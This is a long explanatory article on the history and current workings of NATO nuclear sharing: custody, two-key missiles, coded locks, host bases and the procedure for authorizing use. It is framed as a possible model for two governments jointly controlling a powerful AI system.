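# NATO nuclear sharing: split custody between two governments, and whether it is a model for joint control of AI

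## What nuclear sharing is and who takes part

NATO nuclear sharing is an arrangement under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe while allied air forces provide the aircraft and crews that would drop some of them in a war. It dates from the 1950s, when NATO, the alliance of North American and European states founded in 1949, had begun to plan its defence around nuclear weapons. The name is a little misleading, because the allies share the work, the risk and some of the decisions, but not ownership of the bombs. NATO itself said in a 2022 factsheet that the arrangement "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons".

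At Kleine Brogel, an air base in north-eastern Belgium, eleven aircraft shelters have storage vaults that sink into the concrete floor. The base holds an estimated 10 to 15 nuclear bombs, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group that tracks the world's nuclear forces. A US Air Force unit, the 701st Munitions Support Squadron, guards and maintains the bombs, while the Belgian air force provides the fighters and pilots. If the order came, the Americans would hand over the bombs and the Belgians would fly them to their targets. Neither country could carry out a nuclear strike from Kleine Brogel with only what it keeps there in peacetime.

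In this arrangement, the United States is the supplier state, which owns the weapons, and Belgium is a host state. Custody means guarded possession of a weapon, including the power to refuse others access. The American squadron at Kleine Brogel has custody because it can refuse a Belgian officer who asks for a bomb. Release is the supplier state's authorized handover of a weapon for use, as when the squadron, on orders from Washington, gives a bomb to a Belgian crew.

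Military planners also distinguish two kinds of control. Positive control is the ability to make sure that a weapon can be used when ordered. A commander has it if the bomb is on the aircraft on time and works. Negative control is the ability to prevent a use one has not approved. The United States has it if a pilot who took off with a stolen bomb could not set it off. The two conflict, since each guard or lock added to stop a thief is one more thing that can go wrong when a valid order comes.

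Allies fear abandonment, which means that their protector will not act when needed. *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Ford, 2026) recalls that Europeans spent the Cold War asking whether the United States would risk an American city to save a European one. Allies also fear entrapment, which means that their protector will drag them into a war they do not want. This would happen to a host country if American aircraft launched a nuclear strike from its soil in a conflict that was not its own and the enemy retaliated against the base. Bombs stored in Europe ease the fear of abandonment because they tie American forces to the continent's defence, but they do not ease the fear of entrapment and may well make it worse.

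### The stockpile plan of 1957

The United States committed nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first reached Europe in September 1954. The Eisenhower administration then began to train senior NATO officers in their use and to consider how allied forces might get access to them in a war. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could eventually carry a warhead to an American city, so it became much more pressing to know whether the United States would risk such an attack to defend Europe.

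Two months later the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, proposed a system of NATO nuclear stockpiles. Under its terms, as Kristensen and colleagues describe them, the United States would keep control and custody of the weapons. Only the president could authorize their launch, though in wartime he could delegate that authority to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American officer. Warheads and delivery vehicles would stay apart until the United States released the warheads, and the weapons would then come under NATO control. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, agreed to the proposal, which became NATO's first formal nuclear arrangement.

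The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, like its 1946 predecessor, barred the government from transferring a nuclear weapon to another state, so the weapons had to remain in American custody. The stockpile plan complied with that rule. An ally could own the aircraft or missile, train its crews and keep them close to the warheads, but the warheads remained American until a president decided otherwise.

Before coded locks were introduced, custody depended on people. At least one American custodian had to be with each weapon at all times, including during transport and after a crew had loaded it on an aircraft. The ally was responsible for the weapons' security, so it did much of the guarding, even though the custodian was supposed to be keeping the weapons from that same country.

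Each host country has three layers of bilateral agreements with the United States. An atomic cooperation agreement lets the two governments exchange nuclear information. An atomic stockpile agreement covers how the weapons enter the country, how they are kept there and how the United States would release them. A technical agreement between the two armed services sets out the detailed procedures. The contents of these service-level agreements are highly classified, though Kristensen and colleagues list some of the code names, such as Stone Ax for the agreement with Italy and Pine Cone for the one with Belgium. No single NATO contract fixes each side's rights over the bombs.

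At the peak in 1971 the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, spread over seven countries. It withdrew all the ground-launched and naval tactical weapons in 1991 and 1992, leaving about 700 bombs for aircraft. By 2000 there were 480, and by about 2007 there were 180.

### Bombs, bases and aircraft today

The number is now about 100. In figures updated for the start of 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the United States has 100 to 120 B61 bombs in Europe. The B61 is a gravity bomb, meaning that an aircraft drops it and it has no engine of its own. Six bases in five countries are well established as storage sites; a possible seventh, in Britain, is in dispute. The fullest public breakdown by base is the one from 2023:

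| Base | Host state | Estimated bombs | Who would deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian air force |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch air force |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German air force |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian air force |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | US aircraft based there |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | US aircraft, which would have to fly in |

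The four bases with allied delivery hold an estimated 40 to 60 bombs in total, as do the two with American delivery. On these estimates, only about half of the American bombs in Europe are there for an ally to drop. At Aviano, the United States has the bombs, the aircraft and the pilots, and Italy provides the base. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base the necessary aircraft at Incirlik, so in a crisis American jets would have to come and collect the bombs, or the Americans would have to ship them somewhere else first.

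Allies voluntarily provide dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues counted seven contributors in 2023: the United States, Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, with Greece and Turkey in a reserve role. Turkey's role is unclear. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, includes Turkish F-16 fighters among the delivery aircraft, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) left Turkey out when they named the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe. It is safest to treat Turkey as a host whose own pilots have at most a contingency role.

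Other allies take part without handling nuclear weapons. In 2023 six more members, among them the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary and Poland, had a supporting role under a programme called SNOWCAT, in which conventional aircraft assist a nuclear strike. Such support does not have to involve the bombs in Europe. In October 2026 British and Norwegian F-35s escorted an American B-52 bomber on a nuclear exercise (Allison, 2026, *American bomber escorted by British and Norwegian F-35s*). NATO also rehearses the sharing mission every year, without live weapons, in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. Every ally except France sits in the Nuclear Planning Group, which consults on nuclear policy and would have to approve a nuclear mission.

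All the numbers here are outside estimates, because the governments concerned do not publish how many bombs are in Europe or where. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say they work from official documents, press and think-tank reports and commercial satellite images, and check their findings in private conversations with officials. Their record on the total American stockpile is good. They had estimated 3,708 warheads for September 2023, and the government later disclosed 3,748. Nobody outside government can check the European figure in the same way. Satellite images are of limited help, since the vaults at Kleine Brogel could hold 44 bombs, about three or four times the number the team thinks is there. Much of the public literature, including the nuclear forces chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, comes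 from members of this team, so agreement among those publications is not independent confirmation.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The United States finished producing the new bomb, the B61-12, and deploying it abroad in 2024, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Its tail kit steers it towards its target. The older F-16s and the European-built Tornados cannot use this guidance and would drop it as an unguided bomb, which is one reason the change of aircraft matters. Every host except Turkey has been buying the American F-35A, and NTI already lists Belgian and Italian F-35s among the delivery aircraft. Germany and Italy are replacing a European-built jet with one from the country that supplies the bombs, so even the allied half of the arrangement will depend more on the United States.

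Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and rejoin NATO's nuclear mission with them. The aircraft will be based at RAF Marham in Norfolk, and Kristensen and Korda expect them to give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998. Britain would be an unusual participant because it has its own nuclear warheads, carried on submarines, yet its pilots would train to drop another state's bombs. In July 2026 the government was still working out the size of the fleet and its refuelling needs, according to Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*.

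Specialists disagree about whether American nuclear bombs are already back in Britain. The analyst who writes online as walberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that the United States flew B61-12s there in plain view on 15–18 July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* casts doubt on this, citing American budget documents that called for further work on security and on command and control before the base could take on a nuclear mission. That work was still going on in November 2026. Satellite images in the Federation's *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) show a security fence that will eventually enclose 22 shelters with vaults, up from an earlier plan for 10. News reports now often list Britain as a sixth host without qualification, which is more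 than the public evidence supports. Any bombs at Lakenheath would be for the American jets stationed there, which would increase the share of bombs in Europe meant for delivery by American rather than allied aircraft.

Nuclear sharing may also expand east. On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that American officials were discussing new host countries inside NATO, and that Poland and the Baltic states were the keenest. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) notes that the talks centred on basing dual-capable aircraft and that, according to one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, no agreement was imminent. Lithuania confirmed the same day that it was taking part in discussions, and Poland did so the day after. According to ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026), Poland denied any plan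 to host the weapons themselves. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, described a possible compromise, "nuclear sharing light", in which Poland would have aircraft certified to carry American bombs but no bombs on its soil, and its crews would stand in if German or Dutch aircraft were lost. About two months later the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung named Finland as a possible host alongside Poland and Lithuania. That report comes at third hand, through BlackSeaNews' *НАТО рассматривает размещение ядерного оружия в Финляндии, Литве и Польше*, and should carry little weight until a government confirms it.

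The United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its nuclear weapons in Europe, according to a NATO policy statement updated in May 2026. That seems inconsistent with the common description of nuclear sharing as a system in which two governments each hold a key. The description seems to fit Kleine Brogel, where Belgium has no bombs and the American squadron has no aircraft, but it fits Aviano much less well. Whether two governments must agree before anyone can use one of these bombs matters for proposals that two states jointly control a powerful AI system, because a partner that can forbid use has considerably more power than one that can only decline to help.

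## From nominal custody to coded locks

The image of two governments each holding a key comes from Thor, an American ballistic missile that had two keys. At a conference in Bermuda in March 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to deploy it in eastern England, from where it could reach the Soviet Union. The Americans had wanted to man the sites themselves, which was awkward for the British government at home. Royal Air Force crews therefore operated the missiles while the warheads stayed under American control, as American law required, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

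### The keys to Thor and Jupiter

In 1960 *Time* reported 20 Thor squadrons of three missiles each along the British coast, most with their warheads in position. James Ramey ran the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), through which the US Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, and he described the launch procedure that same year in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The warhead sat on the missile, and a launch required two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an officer of the host country. The American's key fitted a switch on the control board marked War and Peace. Either officer could prevent a launch by withholding his key, so each government had a physical veto over the missile.

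The veto lasted only as long as different people held the two keys. In 1959 a visiting congressman found that the British officer manning a Thor had both. The Defense Department was "indifferent" when it heard, according to *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025), a history of nuclear sharing by a Columbia University political scientist. This one case shows that a two-key system could become a one-key system without anyone changing the equipment or the agreement, though it does not show how common this was.

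Ramey had a different objection, which applied even when the officers followed the rules. In 1958 Defense Department witnesses had told Congress that the nuclear parts of a weapon would stay separate from the aircraft or missile that carried it. Now American warheads sat on British-owned missiles, and Ramey argued that the United States had at most joint custody of them. The military had put the two together for speed. Ramey quotes an early 1960 newspaper story, apparently based on leaks from the administration, reporting that crews could lose precious time arming the missiles if Americans alone held the warheads. Twigg and Scott (2000), who drew on archives and the testimony of RAF officers, found the Thors at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

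The committee learned officially of the two-key arrangement only because it asked. The Defense Department kept the system classified as secret even after journalists toured a Thor base and published photographs of it.

Jupiter, a similar missile, went to Italy and Turkey under the same kind of arrangement. American bombs had been in Turkey since February 1959, and the Jupiters were there from 1961 to 1963, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents at George Washington University. The Jupiters left as part of the secret deal that ended the Cuban crisis. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that in March 1963 the State Department told its embassies to discourage comparisons between the Jupiters' withdrawal and that of the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

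### The aircraft and the sentry

Allied aircraft on quick reaction alert had no second key. This alert kept a few armed aircraft ready to take off at very short notice, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1960 American congressional investigators visited a German airfield and found Luftwaffe planes on routine peacetime alert with nuclear weapons aboard and German pilots in the cockpits.

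The American restraint on them was a single enlisted guard for every plane or two. Betts reports that the guards' instructions for an unauthorized take-off were unclear or impractical. A guard would have had seconds to decide whether to fire on an allied pilot, at an allied base, beside a nuclear weapon. Betts concludes that West Germany had at least a small independent nuclear capability, despite formal American custody of the weapons. His conclusion concerns what German pilots could physically have done and is not evidence that anyone in the German government meant to do it.

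American officials were meanwhile interpreting "custody" very loosely. In January 1960 the State Department defended a plan to supply Britain with Genie, an air-to-air rocket with an atomic warhead, for its Lightning fighters. The nuclear part could not be removed from the rocket, so a British plane would carry the whole weapon. According to a legal memorandum from that month, filed with Ramey's paper, the fighters could take off after a British alert that the American commander in Europe had confirmed. If they landed without firing, "custody" would revert to the United States.

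For custody to revert, it must first have been transferred, but the Defense Department's lawyer argued that no transfer would take place. He added that any transfer would happen in the face of hostilities and so fall within the president's constitutional powers. The department also admitted that it had not worked out how Americans would keep custody of a rocket mounted on a British aircraft. The Joint Committee objected so strongly that the plan stalled.

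Nominal custody had started within the US government. After 1945 Congress gave control of nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed services spent the next decade gaining custody of them. An official Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015) has a chapter called "Split Custody" on the years 1955 to 1957, followed by one on the Defense Department's custody of dispersed weapons in 1958 and 1959. Ramey wrote that "fictions" about who was responsible for the weapons had developed between the two agencies, and he wondered whether the government was now applying the same fictions to foreign countries.

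### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield of California, visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their top secret report of 15 February 1961 described a "fictional weapons custody system" that carried risks of "unauthorized use and accidental detonations".

The investigators worried about three kinds of takeover, which Betts quotes from the report: a "psychotic" individual in the host country's forces might seize a weapon, a group might do so during a "colonels revolution", or the host government might take complete control in a period of extreme tension. The lone sentry had some chance of stopping a deranged pilot but none of stopping a rebel regiment. A host government would not have needed to break in, since its own troops did much of the guarding.

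A State Department summary of the report, published by the National Security Archive, shows that many of the complaints were practical. The subcommittee wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government had agreed to. It wanted American vehicles standing by to evacuate warheads, American means of destroying them, and training manuals in the language of the people who would use them. It thought the Jupiter site in Italy was vulnerable to sabotage, and it opposed building the five planned sites in Turkey, preferring to offer NATO the Polaris missile. It also asked for new means of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse.

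The subcommittee listed six options for custody. The United States could take back complete possession, or return to keeping warheads apart from aircraft and missiles, as Congress had expected in 1958. It could continue the existing fictional custody, or openly share possession with multinational NATO units. It could hand the weapons to an independent NATO force, or to individual allies on varying terms. In a footnote, Ramey had suggested something close to the multinational option, with an international guard force from all the NATO countries serving alongside enough Americans to protect the warheads. Host-country officers would then have neither the means nor the incentive to seize the American key.

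According to the State Department's summary, the inspectors "found what many of them hoped to find" and seemed to assume that only Britain was a reliable nuclear partner on land. Holifield had lobbied against a cooperation agreement with Italy, citing possible coups and too few custodians, but Eisenhower sent it to Congress three days before he left office. The State Department was not neutral either, since it had negotiated the agreements being criticized.

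State Department officials soon conceded much of the case, admitting in a memorandum of 28 February 1961 that the agreements with the allies "neither expressly define nor imply" how American control would work. A typical clause made the United States responsible for custody and provided for American personnel to carry it out. The department had told the Soviet Union that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of these weapons, but it had not seen the technical arrangements behind that assurance, because the Defense Department had never volunteered them. In the summer of 1960, the State Department sent a man to inspect some sites, but he got only as far as Paris because NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, objected to an American inspection of NATO bases.

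According to the memorandum, reading the agreements would not have helped much anyway. Once the military had joined warheads to allied missiles and aircraft, nobody could judge whether custody was genuine without visiting the site. The visits had to be regular, or constant military pressure for greater readiness would wear down the safeguards. The memorandum recommended asking the president to give the State Department a civilian oversight role.

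### What Eisenhower wanted

None of this necessarily alarmed Eisenhower. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Betts follows here, found that Eisenhower wanted the European allies eventually to take over the main burden of their own defence and to have corresponding control of nuclear weapons. The United States would then have "titular possession only" of them.

If so, loose custody was partly deliberate. Betts also attributes it to purely operational concerns, since officers expected any war to turn nuclear at once and wanted to be ready. The two explanations are compatible. Commanders pushed for speed, as the State Department would later complain, and a president who expected Europeans to end up with the weapons had little reason to stop them. But in December 1960 his administration told the Joint Committee that legislation on "joint possession" would be undesirable because it would limit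 American freedom of action.

For a few years, then, an ally could probably have used some American weapons against American wishes. Both sides had positive control of those weapons and neither had dependable negative control. Betts calls this real sharing, unlike the symbolic sharing that followed. He finds no sign that it eased the fear of abandonment, even though an ally with a bomb on its own aircraft did not have to wait for Washington. Few people outside the military knew how loose the arrangements were, so European strategists continued to doubt the American promise.

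### Kennedy and the permissive action link

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and took the opposite view. On 23 February he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was reading the Holifield report and wanted them all to read it. According to the U.S. Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961), he asked whether weapons control conformed to the law, what his own authority was, and whether he should change the procedures. He also raised the possibility that the Europeans would fire their nuclear weapons if a conventional attack were driving them back, and asked how anyone could control that. He then halted deployments of nuclear weapons to allied forces until their security improved.

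Marvin Stern, a Defense Department research official, proposed a remedy, an "interlock" device that would keep a weapon from being triggered. The Joint Chiefs saw no need for changes. John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read Stern's paper and the Chiefs' in July 1961, was more disturbed by the Chiefs' tone than by any single argument. He got the impression that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the president. *The U S Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews reprint of a National Security Archive commentary, describes this episode.

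Pender was not fully convinced by Stern either. He pointed out that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, so it might not settle the argument with Congress about custody. But it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one.

The Berlin crisis made control of nuclear weapons in Europe more urgent, and Kennedy asked for it to be strengthened on 31 August 1961, two and a half weeks after East Germany began to build the Wall. A task force under General Earle Partridge found that weapons in American units had adequate safeguards but that those assigned to allied forces needed protection against seizure, and it recommended "permissive links". Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces by 1 May 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a briefing given that day. His memorandum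 on permissive links for NATO weapons followed in June, and the programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Deployments therefore restarted before most of the locks were in place.

The device became known as the permissive action link, or PAL. It is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. A guard has to be present and alert, understand what is happening, and be willing to use force against people he works with every day. A PAL depends on none of this, and it keeps working after someone has overpowered the guard or driven off with the weapon. It also separates having a weapon from being able to use it, which until then had gone together. The lock gives the guard's side time to recover a stolen weapon, but guards are still needed to limit how long a thief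 has to work on the lock.

The PAL gave the United States an option that did not quite match any of the subcommittee's six possibilities. It no longer had to choose between keeping warheads away from allied aircraft and trusting a sentry. As Betts notes, it could hand weapons to German or Turkish squadrons in an alert just short of war and still decide later whether they could go off.

For that purpose the supplier has to keep the code to itself. If the host's defence ministry had held a copy, the lock would still have stopped a deranged pilot, but it would have been useless against a takeover by the host government, which worried the investigators most. Carnovale's *Joint Nuclear Use Control*, a paper on whether the former Soviet republics could copy NATO's arrangements, gives that fear as the main reason for the locks. From 1962 the United States fitted them to its land-based warheads in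 Europe and South Korea, and even to naval weapons stored ashore there, but not to weapons elsewhere. Officials gave various justifications over the years, but the pattern suggests that they were worried chiefly about allied forces, and less about terrorists.

A coded lock also works only if the code is secret. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the unlock code had been an open secret until 1977, a claim that Kristensen and colleagues repeat in their history of nuclear sharing. Blair was writing about Minuteman missiles in the United States, where he had been a launch officer, so his account does not show that a German pilot could have armed a bomb in 1965. But it does make Carnovale's contrast between Europe and everywhere else look too neat.

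Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the PAL as part of a "dual key" arrangement. The term is confusing because there is only one coded lock, and only the Americans can open it. Once they do, the allied pilot has full control of the bomb until he drops it. The host country can withhold its aircraft and crew, but it has no second code. The Thor launch panel, by contrast, had a British key and an American key that served the same kind of function.

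In Betts's view, the change made fictional custody real but left little substance in the sharing. A host could no longer override an American refusal, and it still had no control over the bulk of America's nuclear forces.

### Custody at the bases today

Allied aircraft are no longer loaded with nuclear bombs in peacetime. The four bases where allies would fly the mission all follow the Kleine Brogel pattern, with the bombs in vaults and an American squadron in charge. The squadron would hand over the bombs only on an order from the American national command authority, as the Federation of American Scientists' *"Most" Nuclear Weapon Sites In Europe Do Not Meet US Security Requirements* explains. To take a bomb without permission, an allied crew would have to get past the squadron, open the vault and then defeat the lock.

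According to Chatham House, the host is still responsible for the perimeter, including its fences and monitors, and for access to the storage sites, while the US Air Force is responsible for the weapons, the vaults and repairs to both. Each government therefore depends on work it does not control. In Belgium, for example, the US cannot simply order better fences, and the Belgian government cannot inspect the vaults whenever it likes.

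That dependence has caused trouble. In 2008 a US Air Force review found that most of the European sites fell short of American security requirements. The quality of guard forces and physical defences varied from base to base, and most sites needed more resources from their hosts. These shortcomings were in the measures that keep people away from the bombs, and did not mean that a bomb had been at risk of detonation. The review suggests that host governments may give such measures a lower priority than Washington does.

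NATO has spent heavily since then. American budget documents from 2022, which Kristensen and colleagues cite, describe a thirteen-year, $384 million programme to improve security, communications and facilities at storage sites in several countries. Satellite images show much of this work. Aviano and Incirlik got new security perimeters in 2015, and Ghedi got a double fence around half of its shelters in 2020. At Volkel in the Netherlands, a high wall now surrounds an area of tarmac near the shelters. Kristensen and colleagues think the area is for the C-17A, the only transport aircraft that the US Air Force authorizes to carry nuclear weapons, so that crews can move bombs in and out quickly. Holifield's subcommittee had asked for an independent American means of evacuation six decades earlier.

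These layers make unauthorized use by an ally much harder than it was in 1960. Chatham House still judges that use by a host without American consent is probably more worrying than American use without the host's consent. Its reasoning rests more on a host's ability to obstruct the Americans at its own bases than on any known weakness in the locks, so it is comparing two unlikely events, not suggesting that either is near.

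### Cyprus in 1974 and Incirlik in 2016

One host state, Greece, did have a "colonels revolution" in April 1967, when army officers seized power in Athens. American nuclear weapons were still in the country in 1971. In July 1974 the regime backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey responded by invading the island.

Greece and Turkey, both NATO members hosting American nuclear weapons, came close to war with each other while American custodians were stationed at bases in both countries. The investigators of 1960 had imagined a different danger, that a host would turn against the United States. The coded locks gave some protection, because a government that seized a bomb would not have gained a usable weapon. But they did not protect the custodians, who would have had to keep the weapons from a host at war. It is much less certain what the United States did to move or secure the bombs that summer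 than that they were in danger, so the crisis is poor evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 tested the host's side of the arrangement more directly. Reports at the time implicated the Turkish commander of Incirlik. The Turkish authorities cut off the base's electricity to make it harder for the plotters to use. Chatham House reports that the nuclear weapons relied on back-up power for five days.

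The reported events come close to the second of Holifield's fears, a revolt by officers of the host country, and one of the suspected rebels commanded the base itself. But Chatham House describes no attempt to reach the vaults. The legitimate government cut the power, for reasons unrelated to the bombs, so even a friendly host acting sensibly in its own emergency could leave the American custodians without mains electricity for most of a week.

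Afterwards an American study argued that the bombs at Incirlik were at risk of seizure and the United States should withdraw all its B61s from Europe at once. The Pentagon would not discuss where its weapons were, but said it had taken appropriate steps to protect its people and facilities, according to Space War's *US nukes at Turkey base at risk of seizure*. In 2019, American officials reportedly reviewed plans to remove the bombs from Turkey. In July 2023, senior officers from the American air force's nuclear staff in Europe visited Incirlik to discuss its role in deterrence, which Kristensen and colleagues take as a strong hint that the bombs were still there.

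Pender's point from 1961 applies here. Anyone who seized a bomb at Incirlik would have found it locked, and Turkey had no code to unlock it. But they would still have had an American nuclear weapon, with its fissile material and its secrets, and leverage over Washington for as long as they kept it. The lock prevents detonation, but recovering the bomb would have depended on American troops or on the Turkish state, which was fighting part of its own army.

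## How a shared nuclear mission would be authorized

An allied pilot could legitimately take off with a usable American bomb only after the US president had released it and the pilot's own government had agreed to the flight. The procedure also involves a military request, consultation among allies and a chain of authenticated orders. NATO has not published all of it, so the sequence below draws on current American safety rules, statements by NATO and the British government, and declassified Cold War documents.

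This account describes a mission from a base such as Kleine Brogel. At Aviano, the United States would not hand the weapon over to Italy, and Italy would have no crew of its own to send.

| Step | Who acts | What passes to the next step | Who could halt it there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | NATO's supreme commander in Europe, or an ally under attack | A release request to NATO headquarters, defence ministries and the nuclear powers | The commander, by not asking | Documented for the Cold War; current messages classified |
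| Consultation | All allies except France, in the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) | The allies' views or, on NATO's 2022 wording, their approval | On the 2022 wording, any member; in Cold War practice, none | Rule documented; procedure classified |
| American authorization | US president | A release order | The president | Documented |
| British authorization | UK prime minister | Consent to the use of British forces, possibly to the whole mission | The prime minister, at least for British forces | Requirement documented; scope inferred |
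| Order to the custodians | US military command | An authenticated execution message to the American squadron at the base | The US command; the squadron, if the message fails authentication | Documented; codes and formats classified |
| Unlocking and handover | American custodians | An unlocked bomb in allied custody | The custodians, until the transfer | Transfer documented; timing of the unlocking inferred |
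| Order to the crew | Host government and its air force | Permission to take off | The host government | Need for assent documented; form of the order classified |
| Flight | Allied crew, under NATO command | – | The host government or the crew | Inferred |

In practice, the steps would be less orderly. The two leaders would probably be talking while the allies consulted, and a host government that meant to refuse would have good reason to say so long before the Americans opened a vault.

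### The request

During the Cold War, a request to use nuclear weapons usually started well below the supreme commander. A 1968 RAND Corporation paper, released by the National Archives, compares the procedure to an army unit's request for any other kind of fire support. A local commander argued that he needed nuclear weapons to hold his ground, and his superiors considered whether he was as hard-pressed as he claimed. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels 2022), a history based largely on declassified files, describes a 1968 NATO exercise in which staff officers practised writing requests that made the situation look desperate enough for political leaders to agree.

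General Bernard Rogers, then supreme commander, told the US Senate in 1982 how he would request permission to use nuclear weapons. He would first send an early notification to get political leaders thinking about permission, then a warning that a request was coming, and then the request itself. The request would go at the same time to NATO headquarters, every ally's defence minister and the two nuclear powers in the arrangement, the United States and Britain. The warnings were necessary because communications were slow. Chatham House cites an estimate that the process would take 24 hours from request to release, though the technology has improved since the period the estimate describes.

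The supreme commander also reports through an American chain of command, because he leads US forces in Europe as well as NATO's. In 1969, American officials considered whether he might sound out Washington informally, without the other allies knowing that he was thinking about using nuclear weapons. They believed the United States had no duty to consult NATO about a formal request until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it.

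### Consultation, if time permits

The allies had been asking for a say since the 1950s. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the North Atlantic Council in April 1954 that the United States would consult them, except where consulting would endanger their security. This left much unsettled, and by 1960 senior officers disagreed about who could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. General Adolf Heusinger, the head of the West German armed forces, believed that the supreme commander needed the Council's unanimous approval. Others believed that American commanders already had authority to use nuclear weapons if attacked. Early in 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, proposed weighted voting or a decision by a smaller group of states, but the United States accepted neither.

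In May 1962 the allies settled for the Athens guidelines, named after the meeting where ministers approved them. The guidelines distinguished three kinds of attack:

- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the opportunity to consult would be "extremely limited".
- After a large-scale conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" that they would consult.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, any decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

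The commitment was therefore firmest when there was most time to honour it. Officials later summarized these conditions as "time and circumstances permitting".

The guidelines did not specify how the Council would reach a decision. That July, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that NATO had never officially defined the procedure. Taylor said the president would release weapons to the supreme commander, who would then use them as the Council or the NATO governments directed. Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander at the time, agreed that the Council would make the final decision after release, but he later hinted that in practice he would have spoken only to the countries concerned. When his successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, was asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with release requests, he said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

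NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) in December 1966, after plans for a jointly owned nuclear force had failed. It gave the allies a larger part in planning instead of a share in owning the weapons. At first, only some allies had permanent seats. A declassified American memorandum held by the National Security Archive lists the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy as permanent members, and Greece, Belgium and Denmark as the holders of three rotating seats at the time. The group dealt with policy in peacetime. In a war, according to Michaels, the allies would have consulted in the Council or in the Defence Planning Committee, where they met without France.

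West Germany, where much of a nuclear war would have been fought, argued in April 1967 that host countries should have a "special influence" on decisions about use. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the country on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, any country providing the warheads, and any country providing or manning the means of delivery. If a Belgian aircraft carried an American bomb from Kleine Brogel, Belgium would qualify because it provided both the base and the aircraft, and the United States because it provided the warhead. If the target were on another ally's territory, that ally would qualify too.

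The rule gave weight to views but gave nobody a vote. Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?*, drawing on Michaels and on Catherine Kelleher's 1987 chapter *NATO Nuclear Operations*, concludes that it fell short of a formal veto and that its practical meaning is unclear. In 1960, Norway had already asked that nobody use allied atomic weapons against targets on its territory without its approval, but Norstad promised only to obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent". West Germany also pursued the matter directly with Washington. President Lyndon Johnson approved separate consultation arrangements with it in March 1968, according to the U.S. State Department's official history.

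That summer NATO's staff sent governments a questionnaire asking who could start a consultation, who would make the final decision and whether the allies should try to reach a common judgement. The United States deliberately did not answer. The other members of the Nuclear Planning Group broadly agreed that the nuclear power would decide and that unanimity was not the aim. But Canadian and British representatives suggested letting the Council veto the use of nuclear weapons after the president had released them. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication.

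Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, told the secretary general in February 1969 that detailed procedures might make the Soviet Union doubt that NATO could act at all. Donald Rumsfeld, who later became defence secretary, said at a NATO meeting in 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view. A 1985 American report concluded that consultation was not legally required and that the chain of command could release a weapon without it.

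The allies did have real influence on the written guidance. In 1969 NATO adopted provisional guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, with criteria for ministers to consider when consulting. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* persuasively presents their drafting as an exemplary case of genuine consultation. But ministers agreed those criteria in peacetime, with months to argue over them, which is quite different from having a say over a particular order during a crisis.

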